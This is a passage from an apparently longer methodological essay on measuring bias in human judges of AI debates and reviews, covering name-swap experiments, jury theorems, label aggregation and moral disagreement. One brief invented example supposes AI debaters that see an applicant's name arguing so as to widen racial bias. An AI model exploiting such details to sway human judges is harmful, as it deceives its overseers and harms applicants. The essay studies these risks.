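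An experimenter would first have to decide whether the debaters may see the name. If they argue about a nameless applicant and the experimenter adds the name afterwards, all judges read the same arguments, so any gap comes from the judges. If the debaters do see the name, they may argue differently about Lakisha than about Emily, and the gap will include whatever the AI systems contribute. Running both versions would separate the two effects, as in these invented figures:

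| What the judges read | Approve Emily | Approve Lakisha | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé alone | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| The résumé and a debate written without the name | 52% | 49% | 3 points |
| The résumé and a debate between AI systems that saw the name | 52% | 43% | 9 points |

In this example, arguments about the applicant's merits halve the gap, but debaters who can exploit the name make the gap larger than it was without a debate. An experimenter who ran only the nameless version would conclude that debate reduces bias.

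An experimenter would need about 8,700 separate verdicts for each name with a debate, and as many without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from 6 points to 3 at the usual level of significance. That is nearly 35,000 verdicts in total, whereas the COVID-19 study had 448 debates. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no would make such a change easier to detect, as would having each judge assess many applicants.

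Irving and Askell acknowledged the problem that debate judges, unlike Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers, would know they were being studied. A larger sample cannot fix this, because a judge who guesses that the experiment is about race can take special care to treat the names alike. The experimenter will then find no gap, even if that judge discriminates at work.

Experimenters can make the purpose harder to guess by showing each judge only one version of an application and by varying many details at once, so that the name does not stand out. Afterwards, they can ask judges what they thought the experiment was about and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently. Some awareness of being observed may be realistic, since people who judge AI outputs for a living know that the developer records their verdicts. However, someone rating their two-hundredth answer of the day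 is probably less guarded than a volunteer in a one-hour study.

### Court judges and an unsympathetic defendant

Court judges are an interesting group to test because their job requires them to ignore irrelevant facts about the people before them. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges an appeal closely based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (the materials are in the study's *Online Appendix*, 2026). The defendant, an army chief, had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was attacking civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The question on appeal was whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically towards those crimes. The prosecution conceded that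 he had not, and that he must go free if the law required this.

Some of the court judges read about Vuković, a Serb who chaired a party called United Serbia after the war. Others read about Horvat, a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers expressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. None of this was relevant to the point of law. The experimenters also varied an earlier decision by the same tribunal, so that it supported the defence in one version and the prosecution in the other.

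The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the court judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants (p < 0.01). Law professors had predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the court judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so an experimenter who relied on those explanations to detect bias would have missed it.

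The experiment had only 32 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It also cannot show which details about the two defendants mattered, because they differed in several ways. Besides nationality, later career and remorse, Horvat had learned of the crimes partly at meetings with NATO about enforcing a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, which might have made him seem like an ally to American judges. One of the briefs also mistakenly said that the tribunal had "required" specific direction, when it should have said "rejected". A correct quotation followed, and the experimenters concluded from the participants' written reasons that nobody had been misled. This is only mildly reassuring, because those reasons also contained no hint of the defendant's influence.

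The experimenters hid their purpose without lying about it. In the invitation, they told the court judges that the study concerned legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, and promised more details and initial results as soon as it was over. They did not mention that the defendants would differ.

Later experiments give a mixed picture. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. Their study was preregistered and nearly twice as large as the earlier one, which is a serious reason to doubt the sympathy effect, although a car accident may arouse weaker feelings than a massacre. The surprising result about precedent has held up better. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found no effect of precedent among 299 court judges from seven countries.

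### Does legal training protect people from bias?

Kahan and colleagues, who ran the gun-control experiment, reached a more favourable view of court judges in a 2016 study of 253 court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants decided whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. In one version the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in the other it was for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. The public's answers reflected their cultural values, and the students' answers did so to a slightly lesser degree. The court judges' and lawyers' answers did not, even though the court judges were as divided as the public over climate change and marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people from bias, but only when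 they are reasoning about law.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed precedent rather than sympathy, and the court judges did the opposite. If experience on the bench protected people from bias in general, the students should have done worse than the judges.

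The two findings are compatible if court judges have learned to set aside their politics but not their feelings about a defendant. Kahan and colleagues compared people with opposing values, so they would not have detected a preference, such as one for Horvat over Vuković, that all court judges shared whatever their politics. Spamann and Klöhn looked for an effect on the group as a whole. Alternatively, the smaller study may have been misleading. Neither study can isolate the effect of training, because nobody was randomly assigned to become a court judge, and court judges are older than students and have gone through a long selection process.

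An earlier study of race suggests that noticing the risk of bias may matter more than training. Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues (2009) gave 133 American trial judges an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with good or bad words, and asked them to decide hypothetical cases. In some cases, the only hint of race was a set of words flashed on a screen too briefly to read. In those cases, judges whose test results showed a stronger preference for white people tended to be harsher after words associated with Black Americans. When the materials stated the defendant's race openly, the white judges treated Black and white defendants about the same. Rachlinski and colleagues thought that judges could control their biases when they saw the need, but the results would look the same if judges behaved well only when they suspected a test.

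These disagreements matter when experimenters pilot a design on whoever is available. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. Like the students, it responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. A team that piloted its materials on students or on that model might have concluded that the defendant's character had no effect and dropped it, although it was the only factor that influenced the court judges.

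### Reviewing a hiring system that is already biased

In many workplaces a person reviews an AI system's recommendation instead of judging a case from scratch. Bias can then come from the system, the reviewer or both. Suppose a system recommends 60% of the men and 40% of the equally qualified women who apply, a gap of 20 points. If the gap is 5 points after review, the reviewers have corrected most of the bias. If it is still 20, they have probably copied it, and if it is 30, they have added some of their own. Experimenters also need one group that reviews a fair system's recommendations and another that judges the cases without AI, to show what the reviewers would have done without the biased advice.

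The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. When they used the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender, but their own preferences still introduced some bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

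Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people and simulated AI systems that favoured applicants of a particular race. Participants who worked alone or with an unbiased system chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Their equal treatment of applicants when working alone is hard to reconcile with the field experiments on employers. Perhaps they guarded against their own prejudice because they knew they were in a study, but did not watch for prejudice in the system. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made participants more likely to choose applicants who defied racial stereotypes about the job.

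People do not defer to AI advice in every setting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on court judges who receive computer-generated estimates of a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date. The estimates have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and court judges often override them. Researchers still know little about when these overrides improve decisions. A court judge may have noticed something useful that the system's data leave out, or may have reacted to the defendant's manner.

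None of this research shows what would happen if a second AI system challenged the first. The reviewers in both hiring experiments were closer to judges in a consultancy than to judges of a debate. An experimenter could give half the reviewers an opponent who argues for the rejected applicant and see whether the gap shrinks. The opponent should sometimes challenge fair recommendations too. Otherwise, reviewers who distrust any challenged recommendation would appear to have recognised bias.

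### When the detail may matter after all

The method depends on agreement that the detail should not affect the answer. When a name signals race, some employers may act on a dislike of Black applicants, while others may use race to guess how productive an applicant will be, which economists call statistical discrimination. Kline and colleagues did not try to separate these motives, because American law forbids employers to act on either. But an employer who relied on an accurate group average would break a legal and moral rule and might still predict well. An experimenter should therefore ask judges whom the company ought to interview, not who is likely to sell the most. If the question is a prediction, the experimenter must make the name uninformative, for example by telling judges that the two groups of applicants perform equally well.

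The problem is more acute when the detail that changes is sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a tool that treats convicted women like convicted men may overestimate how often the women will reoffend. An experimenter who demanded identical forecasts for both sexes would be rewarding inaccurate ones. People who agree on the more accurate forecast can still disagree about whether a court should give a woman a shorter sentence because of it.

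Sometimes the disagreement is about what a word means. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care about that. 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally. The chairman is equally aware of the side effect and equally indifferent to it in both versions, so an experimenter might conclude that moral disapproval had distorted a factual judgement about his state of mind.

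Some philosophers and psychologists accept that explanation. They think people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. Knobe came to argue instead that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, so people who give these answers are using the concept correctly. Richard Holton defended the difference in another way. He argued that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who complies with a norm does so intentionally only if they were trying to comply. On Holton's view, swapping "harm" for "help" changes a relevant fact. An experimenter who used such stories to test for interference would first have to settle this dispute or risk recording a correct use of language as bias.

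The safest course is to ask people from each camp, before the experiment, whether the detail should affect the answer to the exact question the judges will face. The wording matters because most people would agree that remorse has no bearing on whether a burglar broke into a house, but many think it should affect the sentence. If the camps disagree, as they might over whether a burglar's poor childhood calls for leniency, the experimenter cannot count a changed verdict as an error, because the detail's relevance is itself a disputed moral question.

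### Consistent but wrong

A judge can give the same verdict on both versions and be wrong both times. Suppose a share p₁ of judges approve one version and a share p₂ approve the other, and the correct answer is the same for both. If the correct answer is to approve, the error rates are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. If it is to reject, they are p₁ and p₂. Either way the two error rates differ by the gap |p₁ − p₂|, which gives:

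|p₁ − p₂| / 2 ≤ average error rate ≤ 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / 2

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment gives good evidence that names affected employers' decisions, but almost none about how good those decisions were. Callback rates for résumés with white-sounding and Black-sounding names differed by 3.2 percentage points. If each résumé deserved the same response under either name, at least 1.6% of the decisions were wrong, but the share could have been as high as 98.4%. A gap of zero would have been compatible with any error rate.

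Changing the name on an application can't reveal bias in a judge who rejects everyone. Bertrand and Mullainathan got no callbacks from about 83% of the job advertisements in their résumé experiment and had to count these as equal treatment, though some of those employers might have discriminated if the applicants had been stronger. Experimenters learn most from cases that judges find close, where a small bias can change the verdict.

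The method also cannot detect a bias about the question itself. Suppose an experimenter presents a debate on whether longer prison sentences reduce reoffending, and varies only which party proposed them. A judge who wants burglars to suffer might accept the claim in both versions for that reason. This judge has no party bias, but the wish for punishment has still affected the verdict. To detect that effect, the experimenter would need a version in which the evidence supported the opposite conclusion, and would need to know which conclusion the evidence supported.

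Experimenters can catch some of these failures by also varying a detail that should matter. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of the résumés as well as the names, and an employer who ignored both would have been fair but no good at choosing candidates. Spamann and Klöhn similarly varied the precedent as well as the defendant. Their result was worrying because the court judges responded to the defendant but showed no sign of responding to the precedent, though the precedent was weak and a careful court judge might have had good reasons to discount it.

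## Moral and political questions with no agreed answer

To test for ethical bias on a question such as whether ten years in prison is a just sentence for burglary, experimenters need a substitute for an agreed correct answer. They could use the majority's verdict, a statistical estimate based on which judges agree with each other, the opinion of experts, or the answer people would give after ideal reflection. They could also record the whole range of views instead of using a single answer.

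### The majority's verdict

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. A question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every judge has the same probability of choosing the correct answer, and that probability is greater than one half. The judges are also independent, so whether one judge is right does not affect the probability that another is. If these assumptions hold, and the number of judges is kept odd to avoid ties, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows and approaches certainty.

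In a panel of 11, at least six judges must be right, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6, 7, …, 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 raises this to about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

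A larger panel therefore helps only if its members tend to be right about the kind of question they face. Experimenters can check this for questions like the length of a river by looking up the answer, but to check it for whether a prison sentence is just, they would already need the answer that the vote was supposed to supply.

A shared ethical bias also violates the assumption of independence. In the invented figures below, the judges share a bias that affects one question in five.

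| Questions | Share of all questions | One judge right | Majority of 11 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias has no effect | 80% | 70% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Bias misleads the judges | 20% | 20% | 1% | almost 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 60% | 74% | 80% |

Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's favourable case. But the majority's accuracy never rises above 80%, however many judges vote, and in a large panel nearly all the errors are on the questions where the judges share a bias.

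Even when votes are secret, people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake because the same evidence, concepts or surroundings influenced them all. One misleading argument can fool most of the debate judges who read the same transcript.

If we consider only judges who have all read the same misleading argument, their remaining differences may well be independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But these judges are probably wrong more often than they are right, which would violate the theorem's other assumption, that p exceeds one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together in realistic decisions.

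The judges may even be voting on different questions. In a presidential election, some people vote for the candidate who would best promote the public good and others for the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Similarly, one judge may take a "just" sentence to mean the one the burglar deserves, and another the one with the best consequences for everybody. Experimenters can at least fix this by wording the question more carefully.

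### Inferring the answer from who agrees with whom

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to judges who seem reliable. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers on disagreement between the people who label data, describe it as the foundation of many later models. For yes-or-no questions, the algorithm works as follows:

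1. Take the share of yes votes on each question as a first estimate of the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Treating these estimates as correct, calculate each judge's hit rate and false alarm rate, which here are the shares of yes votes when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Re-estimate each answer by Bayes' rule. Start with the prior odds of yes. For every judge who voted yes, multiply them by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. For every judge who voted no, multiply them by (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).
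4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one careful judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, while the others are careless, with rates of 60% and 50%. The careful judge's yes multiplies the odds that the right answer is yes by 4.5, and a careless judge's no multiplies them by 0.8. Seven careless judges would have to vote no to outweigh the careful judge's yes.

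Anthropologists have a related method called cultural consensus theory. Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* (1986) considers a researcher who interviews people about their culture without knowing the right answers or how much each person knows. Under certain conditions, a researcher who has lost the answer key to a test can recover it from the test-takers' answers (University of Manchester, *cultural consensus analysis*).

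A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that people either know the right one or guess at random. If Ana knows a share D₁ of the answers and Ben a share D₂, they agree whenever both know the answer and half the time otherwise:

agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Rearranging gives D₁D₂ = 2 × agreement − 1. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 78% of the questions, Ana and Carl on 70%, and Ben and Carl on 67.5%. The three products are then 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so Ana knows 80% of the answers. Ben therefore knows 70% and Carl 50%. The researcher can now give Ana's answers the most weight without having an answer key.

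Treating a community's shared answer as correct works well when the question is what that community believes or expects. If anthropologists want to know which plants people in a village use for fevers, the villagers' shared answer is the right one, though it doesn't show whether the plants work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a moral example. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The correct amount may depend on the community, and experimenters could find it by asking earlier players how much people should return.

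Both methods assume there is one set of right answers and that people depart from it only through ignorance or carelessness. The assumption fails when judges fall into two camps with different values. Suppose 90% of camp A and 10% of camp B say that a policy is just. On a panel with 60 members of A and 40 of B, 58% would call it just. On a panel with 40 members of A and 60 of B, only 42% would, so the majority verdict changes because the experimenters recruited different people.

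Dawid and Skene's algorithm would make the result look far more certain than a vote of 58 to 42. Suppose the panel answers many such questions, with camp A leaning towards yes on half of them and camp B on the other half. If A has the majority, its members will seem right 90% of the time and B's members 10% of the time. The algorithm will then count a no from camp B as evidence for yes, because B's members seem so reliably wrong. If six members of A say yes and four members of B say no, each of the ten votes multiplies the odds by nine, so the odds in favour of yes are about 3.5 billion to one. If B had the majority instead, with six members saying no and four members of A saying yes, the odds would be about 3.5 billion to one against.

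In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 judges, about 80% in one group and 20% in another, answering 500 questions with two possible answers each. The groups held opposite opinions on some of the questions. Each question received five answers, some of them careless. As the share of divisive questions rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and three similar models still identified the larger group's opinions but became steadily worse at identifying the smaller group's. A researcher using such a model could also mistake careful members of the minority for careless judges.

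Ivey and colleagues instead propose NUTMEG, a model that assumes each group has its own right answer to every question. It recovered both groups' opinions, though less accurately for the minority, because some questions had too few minority answers. Its estimates of how careful each judge was had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older model. This could help experimenters tell dissenting judges from inattentive ones.

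But in NUTMEG, a group's "true" answer is just the answer that its careful members give. If a shared bias leads a whole camp to reject a sound argument, the model will record the rejection as that camp's truth. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, also allow for several "ground truths" when groups hold incompatible views, but they have in mind subjects such as how people perceive leadership, where a consensus defines what is true. People disagree about whether the justice of a prison sentence is that kind of subject.

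### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer when only a knowledgeable minority has it. Everyone answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

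Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. They expect most others to agree, and people who know the right answer also expect most others to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. Suppose people predict on average that 80% will say yes, but only 65% do. The correct answer, "no", is then the surprisingly popular one.

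The method relies on people imagining how the vote would go if an answer were true and if it were false. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95% of people would say so. It isn't, and 65% say it is. Someone who is unsure will predict a figure between the two, which is too high for the wrong answer and too low for the right one. The method works only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and if people roughly agree on how many votes it would get in each case.

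Judges probably cannot meet the second condition on a moral question. They would need a shared estimate of how many people would call a ten-year sentence just if it really were just, and of how many would call it just if it weren't. Without that, the result may depend on how well the camps understand each other. In the panel with 60 members of camp A, 58% say yes. If A's members predict that 75% will say yes and B's predict 45%, the average prediction is 63%, and the method selects no. If they hold the same moral views but predict 65% and 35%, the average is 53%, and the method selects yes.

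### What moral experts could know

Moral expertise is harder to use as an answer key than the scientific expertise that provided one for the debates about COVID-19, because nobody can check a moral philosopher's record against events. Weather forecasters earn trust by making forecasts that come true, and the "superforecasters" whom Irving and Askell hold up as a model for good debate judges earned it by being right about world events.

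Moral expertise could still mean something testable, such as knowing the facts of a case and the arguments on each side, noticing inconsistencies, or ignoring irrelevant details. These skills are useful, but two people could have all of them and still disagree about abortion. Philosophers may also lack some of them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. As with any panel, an expert panel's verdict can also depend on who is recruited. Secular ethicists and theologians, for example, might reach opposite conclusions about assisted dying.

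Another approach is to keep only the questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left ambiguous dilemmas out of the ETHICS dataset, which they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). The dataset has more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict people's moral judgements. This exclusion is reasonable when testing whether a system has a basic grasp of ordinary morality, because a system that approves of pointless cruelty clearly lacks one.

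For a study of ethical bias, however, the filter removes the questions on which opposing camps are most likely to show their biases. Suppose experimenters keep a question only if at least 95% of people give the same answer. If camp A makes up 60% of the group and unanimously supports that answer, the question will pass only if no more than one in eight members of camp B dissent. Judges from both camps could then score almost perfectly and still be badly biased on the questions that divide them. But if a camp makes up only 4% of the group, a question could pass as uncontroversial even if every member of that camp dissented.

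Near-unanimous judgements can also be wrong. In a society where almost everybody approved of slavery, the claim that slavery is acceptable would have passed the filter.

### The answer after ideal reflection

Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a judge would give with unlimited knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made famous. Philosophers generally use it for the state in which a person's moral principles fit their judgements about particular cases, after they have revised each in light of the other.

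Under this definition, a judge's verdict is mistaken if the same judge would have answered differently without the bias, so nobody else's opinion has to be the standard. Two judges could give opposite verdicts and both be right, because each has their own equilibrium, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to remain even at equilibrium.

Experimenters can only approximate these conditions by giving judges more time, better information and the strongest arguments on each side. If a judge then reverses a verdict on the death penalty, the experimenters still have to decide whether the judge has overcome a bias or just given in to a skilful speaker. The definition distinguishes these two cases but doesn't include a way to observe which one occurred.

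These questions may have no right answer. Irving and Askell take seriously an objection from the economist Robert Sugden, that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an "error-prone psychological shell". They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015) criticises economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors.

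One of his examples concerns people who choose a snack for delivery a week later. They are more likely to pick a chocolate bar over an apple if they are hungry when they choose, although their hunger now has no obvious bearing on what they will want next week. Hunger draws their attention to some qualities of the snacks, such as energy, and away from others, such as health. To call the choice an error and identify their "real" preference, somebody would have to say how much attention each quality deserves. Giving them all equal attention doesn't help, because it is unclear whether health and slimness are one quality or two. The economist also can't define the correct amount of attention as whatever reveals the real preference, because that would be circular.

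Sugden also argues that good reasoning might not rank every pair of options. If it doesn't rank the chocolate bar against the apple, the person's choice could still depend on how hungry they are, even after they have corrected every mistake.

A judge sentencing a burglar could be in a similar position. The judge might settle on ten years after thinking first about the victim, but five after thinking first about the burglar's childhood. If neither starting point is a mistake, ideal reflection won't produce a single answer. The objection is weaker for errors that anyone can identify without imagining an ideal judge. A person who supports long sentences only because of a false crime statistic has a reason to reconsider, whatever the right balance between concern for the victim and concern for the burglar.

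Experimenters could test how far the problem extends by giving judges the same large set of arguments in different orders. If the judges' verdicts converged as they read more, that would be some evidence of a stable answer, though not of a correct one. If the order still affected their verdicts after they had read everything and had plenty of time to think, it would be harder to believe that each judge has just one reflective equilibrium on the question.

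### Keeping every view

Some researchers no longer look for a single answer. In an approach called perspectivism, they treat disagreement among the people who label texts as information about those people's views rather than noise to remove. Much of this work concerns offensive language, where any answer key has always been doubtful.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table gives the correlation between each belief or characteristic and the ratings of the prejudiced posts.

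| Belief or characteristic | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that even offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

These are strong associations for a psychological study, but they don't all show that a bias distorted a judgement. The questionnaire on racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists. One of the posts makes light of racism against Black people, so someone who agrees with the post is unlikely to call it racist. Sap and colleagues asked for people's own perceptions and didn't define racism, so a participant who honestly reported not finding a post racist had answered the question correctly.

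The posts in African American English are stronger evidence of bias. They were ordinary remarks about subjects such as a home recording studio, but participants with more racist beliefs tended to rate them as more toxic. The same participants were more lenient towards the prejudiced posts, so being easier or harder to offend in general does not explain their ratings. Dialect is no good reason to find a harmless remark toxic, so this resembles judging a résumé by the applicant's name.

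Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, and the associations with racist beliefs were in the same direction as before. For each post, they chose six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. This is a sensible way to get a range of views, but a majority vote among those six would reflect the researchers' choice of raters as well as the content of the post.

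Newer models are designed to preserve the individual ratings. Some learn a separate predictor for each rater. Others learn a set of numbers that represents each rater's habits and combine it with the text to predict that person's rating. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models individual raters who classify the moral content of texts. It cites earlier evidence that information about a person's own habits helps such models more than information about their demographic group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, which would let researchers find groups with similar views without asking about anyone's politics. In a method called jury learning, developers choose the make-up of a simulated jury and the model predicts its votes. Developers still have to choose between a 60:40 jury and a 40:60 one, but the method makes their choice visible to everyone.

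Researchers have good reason to keep every rating. A majority vote can override the people an insult targets, or the few raters who understand a specialised subject. Xu and Jurgens point out that combining labels is partly a moral decision, because it determines whose view is discarded. Researchers can combine separate ratings later, but they can't recover them from an average.

But some of the ratings are mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, and they warn that confusion and tiredness can look like a difference in perspective. Experimenters can reduce this problem by showing judges some questions twice. That doesn't help when a judge gives the same answer every time because of a racist belief. A model might predict this judge's ratings perfectly, but the ratings may still be wrong.

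Whether that matters depends on what the developers want from the judges. If the judges represent the public, a role Coyne distinguishes from supplying evidence, a full record of their views is the right starting point. If they are supposed to help find the right answer, developers need some reason beyond the record itself to trust certain views more than others.

### What it means for a moral verdict to be wrong

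Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false, and so about what it would mean for a judge to make a moral error. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On their view, if a sentence is unjust, a judge who calls it just is mistaken, as is anyone who agrees. An ethical bias, on this view, is an influence that leads people away from the moral facts, much as political loyalty can lead them away from the facts about crime.

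Anti-realists deny that such independent moral facts exist, but most of them still think moral judgments can be mistaken. Relativists think a moral claim is true or false according to the standards of a person or society, so a judge can go wrong by misapplying those standards. Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes such as approval, and a judge can go wrong by holding attitudes that conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs. Constructivists, whom philosophers often class as anti-realists, think the right answer is the one a suitable process of reasoning would produce. Error theorists think claims about justice are about something that doesn't exist, so "the sentence is just" and "the sentence is unjust" are both false.

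The choice between metaethical theories often makes little practical difference. Suppose Daniel and Yusuf commit identical burglaries, and a judge who believes religion is irrelevant to punishment nevertheless approves ten years for Yusuf and five for Daniel. A realist will say at least one of the verdicts is false. A relativist will say the judge has misapplied a standard, and an expressivist will say the judge's attitudes conflict. Even an error theorist can point out that the judge is inconsistent.

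A second judge gives the same two verdicts but sincerely believes that Muslims deserve longer sentences. This judge is consistent and has no false belief about either burglary. A realist can say that the judge is wrong about what people deserve. A relativist may only be able to say that the judge is wrong by the standards of a society that rejects religious discrimination. An expressivist can condemn the verdict without reservation, and many would call it false, but expressivists don't think such judgments report facts independent of everyone's attitudes. A constructivist will ask whether the judge's principle could survive a fair process of reasoning, for example one in which Muslims have a say.

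Realists think anti-realism makes moral progress hard to explain. They argue that if there were no moral facts, the abolition of slavery would have been a change in attitudes and not the correction of a mistake. Anti-realists ask how anybody could detect such facts, particularly when a whole society shares the same bias. They add that people can regard abolition as progress by their current standards without supposing that those standards describe an independent reality.

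Researchers who use the jury theorem don't have to settle this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires only that the right answer not depend on the vote or the discussion before it, and a standard that a society had already constructed could meet this requirement. Researchers would still need to know whether the judges tend to get that answer right.

The first judge's verdicts break a rule that the judge accepts, so experimenters can count them as interference whatever metaethics they themselves hold. To count the second judge's verdicts as interference, they must assume that religion should not affect punishment. The experiment cannot test that assumption, but the experimenters can state it, and few readers would reject it. If the question were whether abortion is wrong, they would have no comparable assumption that both sides accept.

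## Choosing judges and measuring their leanings

To find out whether a bias changes verdicts, experimenters need judges who have the bias and others who lean the opposite way. For a debate on whether longer prison sentences reduce reoffending, they could recruit people who want harsher sentences and people who want milder ones. They should record those views before the judges read any arguments, because the debate may influence answers given afterwards.

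### What to record before the arguments

Experimenters need to know each judge's general belief, their belief about the specific question being debated, and their confidence. A general belief, such as the view that courts are too soft on burglars, shows which side of the wider dispute the judge is on. The specific belief is the answer the judge would give before the debate, for example on whether reoffending fell after one state lengthened its sentences. Without it, experimenters can't tell whether the debate persuaded a judge or the judge was right all along. Confidence indicates how much evidence it should take to change the judge's mind.

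The 0-to-100 confidence scale that Rahman and colleagues used can be ambiguous. A judge who chooses "true" and reports 20 probably means "only slightly surer than a coin toss", but 20 read as a probability would mean that "false" is more likely. A slider that runs from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other avoids this problem. It also gives the odds that experimenters need to compare how far different judges' confidence moved.

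It also helps to ask judges what they hope is true. Someone may support long sentences because they think burglars deserve them, while believing that long sentences do nothing to reduce reoffending. Their camp alone would suggest that they believe long sentences do reduce it.

Asking judges for their views can affect their verdicts, since people who have just committed to an answer may feel obliged to defend it. Experimenters could ask about general beliefs a week earlier, among questions on unrelated subjects, and ask only a random half of the judges about the item itself. If the two halves reach similar verdicts, asking about the item probably had little effect.

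Finding judges from clearly opposed camps takes a lot of recruiting. Rahman and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and first filtered its members by whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. They then surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158 who gave clear and consistent answers. Fewer than half of those became judges. Someone who suspected a laboratory leak but trusted the vaccines, for example, fitted neither camp. Sharply divided camps make a bias easier to detect, but the results may not apply to people with mixed views.

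### When a camp does not predict mistakes

Two groups of judges with clearly opposed leanings may still make similar numbers of mistakes, as Rahman and colleagues' judges did before the debates. This can happen because the leaning is irrelevant to most items or because each group gets different items wrong.

A pilot without debates can show which items divide the camps. In this invented example, 100 people from each camp answer three questions about prisons.

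| Correct answer | Harsher camp right | Milder camp right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending fell after one state lengthened sentences | 72% | 48% | +24 |
| The cost of each prison place rose faster than inflation | 61% | 60% | +1 |
| Reoffending fell after another state shortened sentences | 45% | 70% | −25 |

Leaning matters for two of the questions, but both camps average 59%, so the effect doesn't appear in their total scores. An experimenter could use those two questions to study bias and keep the question about costs as a neutral comparison. With 100 people per camp, chance can produce a difference of about 14 points on a single item, so it would be wise to retest the chosen items on new people.

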